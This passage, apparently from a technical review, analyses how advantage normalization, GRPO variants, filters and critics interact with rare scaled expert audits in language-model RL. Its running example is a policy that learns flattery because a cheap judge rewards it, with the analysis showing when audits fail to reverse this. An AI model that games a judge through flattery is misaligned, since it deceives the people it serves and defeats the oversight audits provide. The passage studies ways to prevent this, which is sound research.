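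Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks. They found that normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference, while rescaling the critic's prediction targets mattered much more. Their default minibatch held 64 steps, as in the flattery calculation, but their tasks had no rare audits to inflate the spread of the advantages.

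Studies of language models mostly compare a divisor computed from the whole batch with one computed from the responses to a single prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems, using batches of 1,024 responses. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so their standard deviation shrank, and dividing by it produced oversized updates that made training unstable. A tiny divisor magnifies whatever small differences remain, which also explains the +0.50 in the table. Leaving out the division fixed the instability on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones, where rewards stayed varied. Of the combinations they tried, subtracting each prompt's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch was the most robust.

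Hu and colleagues tested the same combination on math problems that a model solves with Python tools. It averaged 24.1% accuracy, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The methods also differed in other ways, including how they computed the KL penalty, so the divisor alone may not explain the gap. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalizing by minibatch, normalizing by prompt and using no division. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that batch-level, prompt-level and no division performed similarly, and adopted the batch-level version as "theoretically sound and marginally better".

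The clearest failure comes from document search. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), batch normalization made training almost useless because the difficulty of each query dominated the advantages. Subtracting the mean within each group of responses worked best.

All of these experiments gave every response an ordinary reward, so none tested what happens when the divisor depends mainly on whether an audit occurred. Findings that normalizing rewards across a batch is harmless or slightly helpful are therefore weak evidence about training at an audit rate of 1%.

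### Why practitioners normalize

Normalization controls the size of updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make them vanish. The textbook recommends normalizing for its practical benefits, while accepting that it changes the exact direction of the gradient. The benefits are greatest when rewards come on several scales. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) acknowledges that its proof about the average gradient no longer holds when the standard deviation is taken from the same group of attempts. It still reports better driving with that divisor than with a fixed constant or no divisor, and attributes the benefit to rewards that vary in scale between scenes and parts of the task. In contrast, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026)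 found that training on open-ended writing tasks with finely graded rewards improved faster when a fixed factor of 6 replaced division by each group's standard deviation.

Audits give developers a further reason to rescale. If half the outputs are faulty, lowering the audit rate from 28% to 1% raises the standard deviation of the scaled audit reward from about 1.2 to about 7.1. A learning rate that worked in a pilot with frequent audits would produce updates nearly six times as noisy. But a developer who knows p and has a rough estimate of q can calculate the new standard deviation before training and divide the reward by it. This controls the size of the updates, and the current batch's audits don't affect the divisor.

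## Scoring responses against others to the same prompt

GRPO applies the whitening formula within small batches, often of eight responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a form of PPO that needs less compute, because the group's mean reward replaces the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. At an audit rate of 1%, most groups of eight contain no audit, and nearly all the others contain exactly one.

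### One non-zero reward in a group of eight

The trainer takes the rewards of the G responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation σ_G. The result for each response is its advantage, and the trainer multiplies the gradient of every token in the response by that advantage.

Suppose one of eight responses has reward c and the other seven have 0. The mean is c/8, so subtracting it leaves 7c/8 for the one response and −c/8 for each of the others. The standard deviation is √(c²/8 − c²/64), or |c| · √7/8. Regardless of the size of c, dividing by the standard deviation gives the one response an advantage of magnitude √7, about 2.65, with the same sign as c. Each of the others gets an advantage of magnitude 1/√7, about 0.38, with the opposite sign.

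| The group's only non-zero reward | Value | Its advantage | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge score | +0.1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| expert's +1, not divided by p | +1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| expert's +1, audit rate 1% | +100 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| expert's +2, audit rate 1% | +200 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| expert's −1, audit rate 28% | −3.57 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| expert's −1, audit rate 1% | −100 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

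Some code divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which changes the two numbers to 2.47 and 0.35. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) also proves that a lone reward of any size reaches the √(G − 1) limit on whitened values. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, whitening keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

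When all rewards come from audits, the 1/p factor cancels however many audits a group contains, because multiplying eight rewards by 100 also multiplies their standard deviation by 100. This does little harm if the expert's non-zero verdicts all have the same size. The audited response gets √7 times the sign of its verdict, the contributions of the other seven average out to almost nothing, and the average gradient is about √7 · p times the policy gradient. At p = 0.01, the average gradient points in the right direction but is about 1/38 as long, which a higher learning rate can correct. The cancellation matters more when verdicts differ in size. In the earlier example of a good answer worth +1 and a better one worth +2, each gets +2.65 if it is the only audited answer in its group, so these groups do not favor the better answer.

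Adding a judge score does much more damage. The flattery example shows this with a policy that flatters half the time. In a group with four answers of each kind and no audit, the standard deviation is 0.05, as in the larger batch. If the expert audits one of the flattering answers, the standard deviation rises to 33, and that answer gets about −2.65 instead of −99.9. Averaged over all possible groups, the gradient for the flattery parameter is +0.44. The judge alone would give +0.46, and an expert who checked every answer would give −0.46. The audits should have reversed the average gradient, but they reduced it by only about 5%. It turns negative only if the expert audits more than about a quarter of all outputs.

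An expert may also score correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0. Zero divided by p is still zero, so an audited failure gets the same reward as an unaudited output. In a group with one audited success, the trainer gives −0.38 to audited failures, unaudited failures and unaudited successes. If the only audits in a group found failures, all the rewards are zero and the audits have no effect on the update. Without the division by σ_G, the average gradient would still be correct, since successes average 1 and failures 0. But when most outputs are failures, most audits would contribute nothing to the gradient. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 gives every audited output a nonzero reward. Li and colleagues' correction also avoids the problem wherever the judge was wrong, because an answer that the judge scored 1 and the expert scores 0 receives 1 − 1/p, or −99 at an audit rate of 1%.

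### Groups without an audit

At an audit rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no audit. If only the expert gives rewards, these groups have no effect, because every reward equals the group's mean. If a judge also scores the responses, these groups train the policy on the judge's preferences at full strength.

*DAPO* (2025) adds a filter to GRPO that discards any group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If rewards came only from audits, training with such a filter would generate about 13 groups for each one kept, even if every audit produced a non-zero reward. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch in ordinary training on school mathematics. The expert would also have more work, since a filtered batch of 32 groups would take about 3,300 responses and 33 audits, compared with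 256 responses and two or three audits without the filter.

The discarded groups would have contributed zero gradient, so leaving them out makes the average update larger without changing its direction. Several criticisms of the filter therefore concern efficiency more than bias. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for limiting training to prompts of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calculates that on hard prompts it increases the average penalty for an incorrect response far more than the average advantage of a correct one. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that a single response's advantage is biased once equal-reward groups are excluded, whether or not the trainer divides by σ_G. Within each remaining group, though, the positive and negative advantages still sum to zero. The experimental evidence is mixed. *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance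 faster with the filter, but in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, the filter hindered further improvement after about 75 steps.

A filter can bias the audits if it ignores the audit reward. DAPO's filter tests whether answers are correct. If a developer substitutes the judge's verdict, the filter will discard every group in which the judge accepts all the answers, even if the expert has just found a fault in one. Such groups become more common as the policy learns to satisfy the judge. At the 99.4% acceptance rate that the faulty check reached in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, a judge would accept all eight answers in about 95% of groups. The developer can avoid this bias by applying the filter to the total reward, including the scaled audit reward.

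### Dr. GRPO and the two divisors

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced two biases in GRPO to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each response.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or fails. If one response in eight is correct, the average size of an advantage before the division is 44% of what it is when four are correct. After the division it is 66%. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that very easy and very hard prompts still get too little weight, which is compatible with these numbers. With audits, the extra weight goes to groups in which the expert checked nothing. In the flattery example, the two standard deviations, 0.05 and 33, differ by a factor of about 660.

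The length bias arises because GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which divides each response's gradient by its length. The same penalty therefore counts a tenth as much on a 1,000-token response as on a 100-token one, so a policy can reduce its penalties by writing more when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length.

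The coin flip that selects a response for audit doesn't affect its length, so under this divisor random audits still give the same distorted gradient, on average, as full checking. Many libraries have since switched to dividing by a token count. *PrAg-PO* (2026) uses a version that divides by the total number of tokens in a group, and lists TRL, verl and slime among the libraries with a token-level loss. If the expert audits one response in a group and the other seven have 100 tokens each, lengthening the audited response from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the total from 800 to 1,700. The weight of its penalty then falls by slightly more than half, instead of the nine tenths it would fall if divided by the response's own length. If the total covers a large batch, the effect of one response's length is negligible.

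Liu and colleagues propose a fix called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. The advantage is then R − R̄, which matches a leave-one-out baseline up to a constant factor. For audits, this restores the effect of dividing by p. In the flattery example with groups of eight, the average gradient becomes −0.20 instead of +0.44.

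To test the remedy, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect responses much shorter, without lowering benchmark performance. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs. It solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That result depends on the whole training setup, including the base model and the prompt format, so it is weak evidence of the effect of the two divisors alone.

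### Arguments for keeping the standard deviation

One defense of the division is that it only changes the objective to another sensible one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √s, where s is the policy's success rate on the prompt. This function always rises with s, so the best policy for any one prompt stays the same. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as the group size G grows, GRPO approaches the direction of the policy gradient, with an error of order 1/G. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO reduces these biases but increases the variance of the gradient.

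The two mathematical results assume groups large enough that the sample standard deviation is close to its true value. With scaled audit rewards, that would require many audits per group, but a group of eight contains 0.08 audits on average. The arcsine result also assumes that each response either passes or fails, whereas an audited reward in the flattery example can be −99.9, 0 or 0.1.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models had to predict the probabilities of random outcomes, so luck partly determined their reward. Dividing by the standard deviation made them overconfident, while skipping this step gave an approximately unbiased gradient and well-calibrated predictions. Audits add similar randomness, because the same output can earn very different rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* provides evidence that the division can affect where training ends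 up as well as its speed. With a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the mix of two answers at which training settles by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predicted mix for groups of four and of eight.

The best reason to keep the division in an audit scheme is that it caps each advantage at 2.65, so no single verdict can cause an enormous update. However, the fixed divisors described earlier also control update size, without introducing the bias.

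### More negative advantages than positive ones

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, studied tasks on which a policy rarely succeeds. With pass/fail rewards and a success rate s, a response has a positive advantage if it succeeds and at least one other response in its group fails. It has a negative advantage if it fails and at least one other succeeds. The probabilities are

P(A > 0) = s · (1 − s^(G−1))

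P(A < 0) = (1 − s) · (1 − (1 − s)^(G−1))

With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, about 10% of responses get a positive advantage and 47% get a negative one, so negative advantages are almost five times as common. The ratio approaches seven as successes become rarer.

Rare audits put almost any task in this range. If half of all answers are correct but the expert audits only 1%, only 0.5% of responses receive a positive reward, and there are about 6.9 negative advantages for each positive one. Many of the negative advantages go to correct answers the expert didn't check. If the expert only penalizes faults, the signs are reversed, with one large negative advantage for every seven small positive ones.

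To restore the balance, Sana and colleagues multiply negative advantages by a weight α between 0 and 1. Their method, hysteretic policy optimization (HPO), also drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces each response's length with the average length in the batch. An adaptive version sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the current batch, kept between 0.4 and 1. They tested it on TeleLogs, a task of diagnosing faults in 5G networks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight responses.

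| Method on TeleLogs | Final reward | Mean response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |
| HPO, α = 1 (no reduction) | 0.72 | 696 |
| HPO, α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| HPO, α = 0 (positive advantages only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| HPO, adaptive α | 0.84 | 686 |

With α = 1, the method is close to Dr. GRPO and did no better than GRPO, so the improvement on this task came from reducing the negative advantages. The gains were less consistent on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. After 1,000 steps on puzzles with four numbers, the adaptive version scored 0.65 to GRPO's 0.58 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and both scored 0.58 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

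Counting positive and negative advantages exaggerates the imbalance between them, because a group's advantages sum to zero. If one response in eight succeeds, its advantage is seven times the size of each failure's, which exactly offsets the seven failures. The adaptive rule, which Sana and colleagues present as a heuristic, assumes that positive and negative advantages produce gradients of similar size. For audits, any α below 1 reduces the expert's penalties. An α of 0.6 would cut each penalty by 40%, although raising the learning rate or the audit rate could partly compensate.

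### An unbiased correction that normalization removes

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, took a reward that is unbiased on paper and put it through GRPO-style training. They assume an automatic checker that accepts an incorrect answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R̃ is its verdict, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the corrected reward is

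R̂ = (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

In Cai and colleagues' main experiments, ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, so an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A correct answer averages 0.8 · 1.29 − 0.2 · 0.14 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0.1 · 1.29 − 0.9 · 0.14 = 0, the same rewards a perfect checker would give. They call this adjustment the backward correction.

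Their second method, the forward correction, needs only ρ₁. It multiplies an accepted answer's gradient by ρ₁ and a rejected answer's by ρ₁ − 1. In this example the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8, which average to 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for incorrect ones. The average update has the same direction as the policy gradient for a perfect checker and 70% of its length. Because this method doesn't divide by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, it avoids very large values when the checker is bad.

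Cai and colleagues describe the corrected reward, R̂, as a drop-in replacement in algorithms such as GRPO, but they show in an appendix that GRPO's usual normalization cancels the correction. R̂ is the checker's verdict multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so the advantages are the same as for the uncorrected verdicts, apart from the effect of ε. Subtracting the mean is enough to cancel the forward correction, which differs from the raw verdict only by a constant. The normalization also cancels 1/p when all the rewards come from audits.

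Cai and colleagues therefore changed the trainer. For the backward correction, they subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they use the two multipliers directly and, by default, no group baseline.

They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, scoring responses in groups of eight, and tested them on six benchmarks with 16 samples per problem. With artificial errors at the rates above, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with a perfect checker. Uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside mathematics. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 60.7% before training, 50.0% after uncorrected training, 60.8% with the backward correction and 61.3% with the forward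 one.

In a harder test, the checker wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on the mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Cai and colleagues also deliberately gave the trainer wrong error rates. The backward correction performed worse when the rates were too high, because its divisor became too small. The forward correction was much less sensitive to wrong rates.

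They then tested the forward correction on a real checker, a rule-based program that often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked a random 10% of the rejections. The trainer divided the number of overturned rejections by 0.1, the same weighting an audit scheme uses, and used the result to estimate ρ₁. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

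| Model | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with random rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Changing the reward to 1 wherever a recheck overturned a rejection lowered the average for three of the four models. The forward correction then raised all four above their averages with the rule-based checker, by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. It suits audits partly because the division by 0.1 applies to a count over many responses, which the trainer also smooths over time, so no single response receives a reward ten times too large.

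It is less clear why the corrections worked. If the error rates are constant, the uncorrected verdict averages 0.1 plus 0.7 times the true reward. The constant 0.1 drops out of the average gradient, so in a plain policy-gradient method the uncorrected verdicts would still push the policy in the right direction, only 30% less strongly. The expectation argument therefore implies that either correction should do little more than lengthen the step. The large gaps between the runs must have other causes, which may include the baseline, PPO's clip, the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation. The comparison cannot separate these causes because no run combined uncorrected verdicts with the modified trainer.

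Neither correction could repair a judge that rewards flattery, because both preserve its ranking of answers by average verdict. Cai and colleagues note that a bias remains when errors depend on a response's style as well as its correctness, and they recommend combining the correction with a better checker. Individual audits can reverse the judge's ranking because they add information about particular answers, but only if the trainer preserves the size of the verdicts.

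## Training a critic on rare, large rewards

PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, the network that GRPO replaced with the group's mean reward. The critic predicts the reward for a finished response from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. It learns by comparing its predictions with the actual rewards. At an audit rate of 1%, an output that the expert would score 1 receives a reward of 100 if it is audited and 0 otherwise. The critic should predict the average of these rewards, which is 1, even though the output never receives a reward of 1.

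### Squared error has the right target

Most critics minimize squared error. If a critic predicts v and the reward is Y, the average loss splits into two parts:

E[ (v − Y)² ] = (v − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

The variance does not depend on v, so the best prediction is the conditional mean of Y, its average given everything the critic can see. The scaled audit reward has the same conditional mean as the expert's reward under full checking, so the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is still correct however rare the audits are.

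Getting close to that value takes a lot of data. With p = 0.01 and a true reward of 1, the scaled audit reward has a variance of 99. Its average over n visits therefore has a standard error of √(99/n), where a visit is any output for which the critic should make the same prediction. A standard error of 0.1 requires 9,900 visits, of which the expert audits about 99. At an audit rate of 28%, about 260 visits would be enough.

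A neural network critic can pool visits from similar prompts, which helps. But an audited response of 1,000 tokens gives the critic up to 1,000 targets, each equal to 100, that all come from one random decision to audit. Together they carry no more information about the audits than a single visit.

The policy also changes while the critic is learning. *TPPO* (2026) points out that under pass/fail rewards a critic estimates the current policy's chance of success, so its target changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the critic moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. To keep the long-run standard deviation of the estimate at 0.1, the fraction has to be about 0.0002. At that rate, the critic needs about 5,000 visits after the policy changes to close 63% of the gap to the new value.

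### Huber losses and PPO's value clip

Statisticians often use a loss that reduces the influence of extreme observations. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is 0 when 99% of the rewards are 0. The Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors and grows only linearly beyond a threshold δ, so the gradient from any single error, with respect to the prediction, is at most δ in size.

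With δ = 1 and a prediction v between 0 and 1, each reward of 0 pulls down with force v, and each reward of 100 pulls up with force 1. The forces balance when

(1 − p) · v = p, so v = p / (1 − p)

which is about 0.01 at an audit rate of 1%. The true value is 1, and more data won't close the gap. An output that deserves 2 also gets a prediction of 0.01, because the loss treats errors of 100 and 200 alike. The prediction reaches 1 only if the threshold is at least 99, at which point the loss is squaring every error that occurs.

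In the earlier example, the Huber critic's estimate for a flattering answer settles at +0.09 instead of −0.9. DQN would have had the same problem even without its reward clip, because it also clipped its prediction errors to ±1, as van Hasselt and colleagues note.

Some PPO code limits how far the critic's prediction can move on each batch. If V_old is the prediction at the time the policy sampled the batch, the loss for a target Y is

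max[ (V − Y)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − Y)² ]

With V_old = 0, ε = 0.2 and a target of 100, the second term stays fixed at 99.8² once V passes 0.2. It is then the larger of the two terms, so the target stops pulling V upwards. Targets of 0 in the same batch still pull V down.

Suppose each batch holds 16 similar outputs that deserve a reward of 1, and the critic fits them as closely as the loss allows. Under plain squared error, the critic would predict the batch average, which is 0 in 85% of batches and usually 6.25 in the rest. These predictions are very noisy but average 1. With the clip, the prediction falls by up to 0.2 in 85% of batches and rises by 0.2 in the rest, so over time it averages only about 0.04. The bias is smaller in batches large enough to contain many audits. It disappears if the trainer takes a single gradient step per batch, because V still equals V_old when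 the trainer computes that step. But *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives Atari settings that amount to 16 steps per batch.

A developer loses little by turning this clip off. According to the ICLR Blog Track, Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that it helps, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that it hurts.

### Pop-Art and squashed targets

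Pop-Art controls the size of the targets without changing what the critic estimates. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ, and converts the network's output g back to an ordinary prediction, V = σg + μ. When the statistics change, it also rescales the last layer's weights w and bias b:

w_new = (σ / σ_new) · w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

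These changes keep every prediction V the same. Without them, an audit that doubled σ would also double every prediction's distance from the mean, even for prompts unrelated to the audited one.

For an output that deserves a reward of 1, the statistics settle near μ = 1 and σ = 9.95, so a target of 100 becomes 9.95 and a target of 0 becomes −0.1. This rescaling is linear, so the conditional mean still minimizes the squared error, but it helps with step sizes. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers, because the errors and the last layer's weights both double. By that rule, multiplying rewards by 100 could make those updates 10,000 times as large.

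The order in which the trainer updates the normalization statistics and the network matters most at the first audit. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* moves its statistics 0.03% of the way towards each new target and doesn't let σ fall below 0.0001. Suppose every reward has been 0 until the first audit gives a reward of 100. If the trainer updates the statistics first, σ jumps to 1.7 and the normalized target is about 58. If it updates the network first, as the multi-task agent does, σ is still 0.0001 and the normalized target is a million. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that updating the statistics first keeps the normalized target within a fixed bound, whatever the rewards are.

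But updating the statistics first lets the current audit affect its own divisor, as in the running normalizers that include the current reward. The bias is small. Once the statistics have settled, an audited reward of 100 raises σ² by about 3%, so it affects the lower layers up to 3% less than it should. A developer can avoid both problems by updating the network first and setting a much higher minimum for σ.

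*Return-based Scaling* compared Pop-Art with squashing the targets through a "signed hyperbolic" function, which in its usual form replaces a positive target x with roughly √(x + 1) − 1. A target of 100 becomes 9.05. The critic learns the average of the squashed targets, 0.09, which converts back to a prediction of 0.19. Squashing is safe for large targets that are predictable, but not for audited rewards, whose size depends on a random draw.

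### Critics that classify

A critic can also treat prediction as classification. It divides a fixed range of rewards into bins and assigns each bin a probability. Its prediction is the average of the bin centers, weighted by those probabilities. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. HL-Gauss, one version of this approach, uses a bell curve to spread each target over neighboring bins instead of putting it all in one.

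Cross-entropy is lowest when the critic's probabilities equal the average of the target distributions. If the range includes 100, the critic learns to put about 1% of its probability near 100 and 99% near 0, so its prediction, the mean of that distribution, is about 1. Smoothing adds a small error at the ends of the range, where half the bell curve is cut off. With bins of width 1 from 0 to 100 and a bell curve of standard deviation 0.75, the prediction would be about 1.7. Extending the range a few bins past the smallest and largest rewards fixes this.

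A range that excludes 100 distorts the prediction far more. A developer might reuse a critic built for pass/fail rewards, with a range of 0 to 1. If the code clips targets to that range, the 100 becomes 1 and the prediction settles near 0.01, as it does under a Huber loss.

Classification also limits the gradient from any single target, since the loss compares probabilities and no probability can be off by more than 1. But it doesn't reduce the number of audits needed. An error of 0.001 in the probability assigned to values near 100 shifts the prediction by about 0.1, and estimating that probability to within 0.001 still takes about 9,900 visits.

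In *Start Classifying* (2026), an HL-Gauss critic replaced a squared-error critic in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. A version that put each target in a single bin scored 14.9%, so having more outputs does not explain the gain. The rewards in these runs were pass or fail. Results from video games are less clear about random rewards. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), agents that learned from recorded Atari games lost performance more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error as noise in the rewards increased. Agents that learned by playing did better with HL-Gauss only if the games themselves were deterministic.

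### When a wrong critic biases the policy

*Le Critique* (2026) describes using a critic as a baseline or as a source of bootstrap targets, which are predictions used in place of rewards that have not arrived yet. How much harm a wrong critic does depends heavily on which role it has.

With the critic as a baseline, the advantage is

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before token t. The prediction is fixed before the policy chooses token t, so it drops out of the average gradient like any other baseline. This is true of every critic described above, even one that predicts 0.01 when the true value is 1. *Le Critique* gives its critic a reference solution, or the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and the advantage remains unbiased. The only information the critic must not use is the audit of the current output. A trainer that updates the critic on a batch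 before computing that batch's advantages would break this rule.

A wrong baseline adds noise, but this hardly matters because the audits already add so much, and even a perfect critic can't predict which answers will be audited. In the flattery example, with both answers equally likely, the true average reward is −0.45. Using that as the baseline lowers the mean square of the gradient estimate by only 0.4% compared with no baseline, and a baseline that is off by 1 raises it to about 2% above its minimum.

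Bootstrapping could reduce this noise a great deal. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, mixes the final reward with the critic's predictions for later states. When the only reward comes at the end, n tokens after token t, and there is no discount for delay, the GAE advantage is

Aₜ = (1 − λ) · [ V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · V(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹ · V(sₜ₊ₙ) ] + λⁿ · R − V(sₜ)

At λ = 1, the later predictions drop out, leaving the full reward minus a baseline. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, a reward 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, and the critic's predictions make up the other 99.4%. The errors in those predictions do not cancel, because the predictions depend on token t, which is part of sₜ₊₁.

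Suppose a response commits to flattery 100 tokens before its end, and λ is 0.95. An accurate critic predicts −0.9 from then on, so the token that commits to flattery gets an advantage close to −0.9 whether or not the expert checks the answer. The audits' contribution to the standard deviation of that advantage falls from about 10 to 0.06. With the Huber critic, which predicts +0.09, the average advantage is +0.08, and training encourages flattery. At λ = 1, the same faulty critic would leave the average at −0.9. Bootstrapping turns rare audits into a steady signal only to the extent that the critic has already learned from thousands of earlier outputs.

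### Critics for language models

The critic's starting point can bias bootstrapped advantages before training has produced any audits. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits work on VC-PPO, a variant of PPO, with identifying two sources of bias: the common practice of starting the critic from a copy of the reward model, and the shrinking weight that GAE gives to a distant reward. In an audit scheme, the critic would start as a copy of the judge, so it would predict +0.1 for flattery from the first step. At λ = 0.95, the policy could learn to flatter long before enough audits had corrected the critic.

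*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that value models are resistant to reward hacking and robust to imperfect models, because a baseline doesn't change the objective on average. For audits, this argument holds only at λ = 1. The paper also adopted VC-PPO's remedies, training the critic in advance and using λ = 1 for the critic's own targets, but found that they weren't enough to make the critic accurate.

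Critics also tend to miss sudden changes within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value at several points in a response by sampling multiple continuations from each. These values often changed sharply while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. The paper attributes this partly to redundant updates from neighboring tokens, and training the critic on only three well-separated points per response reduced the problem. A flat critic would be a problem when audits are rare and training uses bootstrapping. If its prediction hardly changes when an answer turns to flattery, GAE assigns hardly any blame to the tokens responsible, unless they are near the end.

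*Start Classifying* found that λ = 1, which is also the safe choice for audits, worked best for the policy. This makes its gains from a better critic harder to explain, because at λ = 1 the critic affects only the noise of a plain policy gradient. Lower noise may explain all of the gains, but the critic could also matter through the nonlinear parts of PPO, which respond to the size of each advantage as well as to the average. *TPPO* assumes pass/fail rewards and leaves other kinds to future research, so neither result shows how well a critic would handle a target of 100 that appears once in a hundred outputs.

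### Simulated robots with most of their rewards removed

Romoff, Piché and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct test of rare rewards in PPO in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots and replaced the reward with zero at randomly chosen time steps. They also tried a version of PPO in which an extra network learned to predict the reward from the robot's state, its action and the next state, and the critic trained on these predictions instead of the observed rewards. The table gives average returns over the last 100 training episodes, in ten runs with different random seeds.

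| Task | PPO, no rewards dropped | 80% dropped | 90% dropped | 95% dropped | 95% dropped, with learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 1,293 | 1,239 | 98 | 593 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 1,655 | 679 | 601 | 1,384 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,721 | 1,024 | 1,032 | 1,863 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −10.8 | −15.6 | −53.3 | −44.3 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO's performance barely fell until 90% of the rewards were dropped, and then it nearly stopped learning. On Walker2d and Hopper, it lost much of its performance between 80% and 90%. Learned rewards helped on all four tasks when 95% of rewards were dropped, but their effect was mixed at 80% and below, and on Reacher they reduced performance at every level from 60% to 90%. The predictor's inputs also mattered. On HalfCheetah with 95% dropped, a predictor that received only the robot's state led to a return of −376, far below PPO without any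 predictor.

Romoff and colleagues did not divide the remaining rewards by the chance of keeping them. When they dropped 95% of the rewards, the average reward therefore fell to a twentieth of its original size, though they point out that the ranking of policies stayed the same. Training on learned rewards improved the results, which suggests that noise caused part of the collapse, because a reward predictor is trained to predict the same average and its output varies less. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from the effects of smaller rewards or bias in the rest of PPO, because no run restored the scale of the rewards or removed PPO's nonlinear steps.

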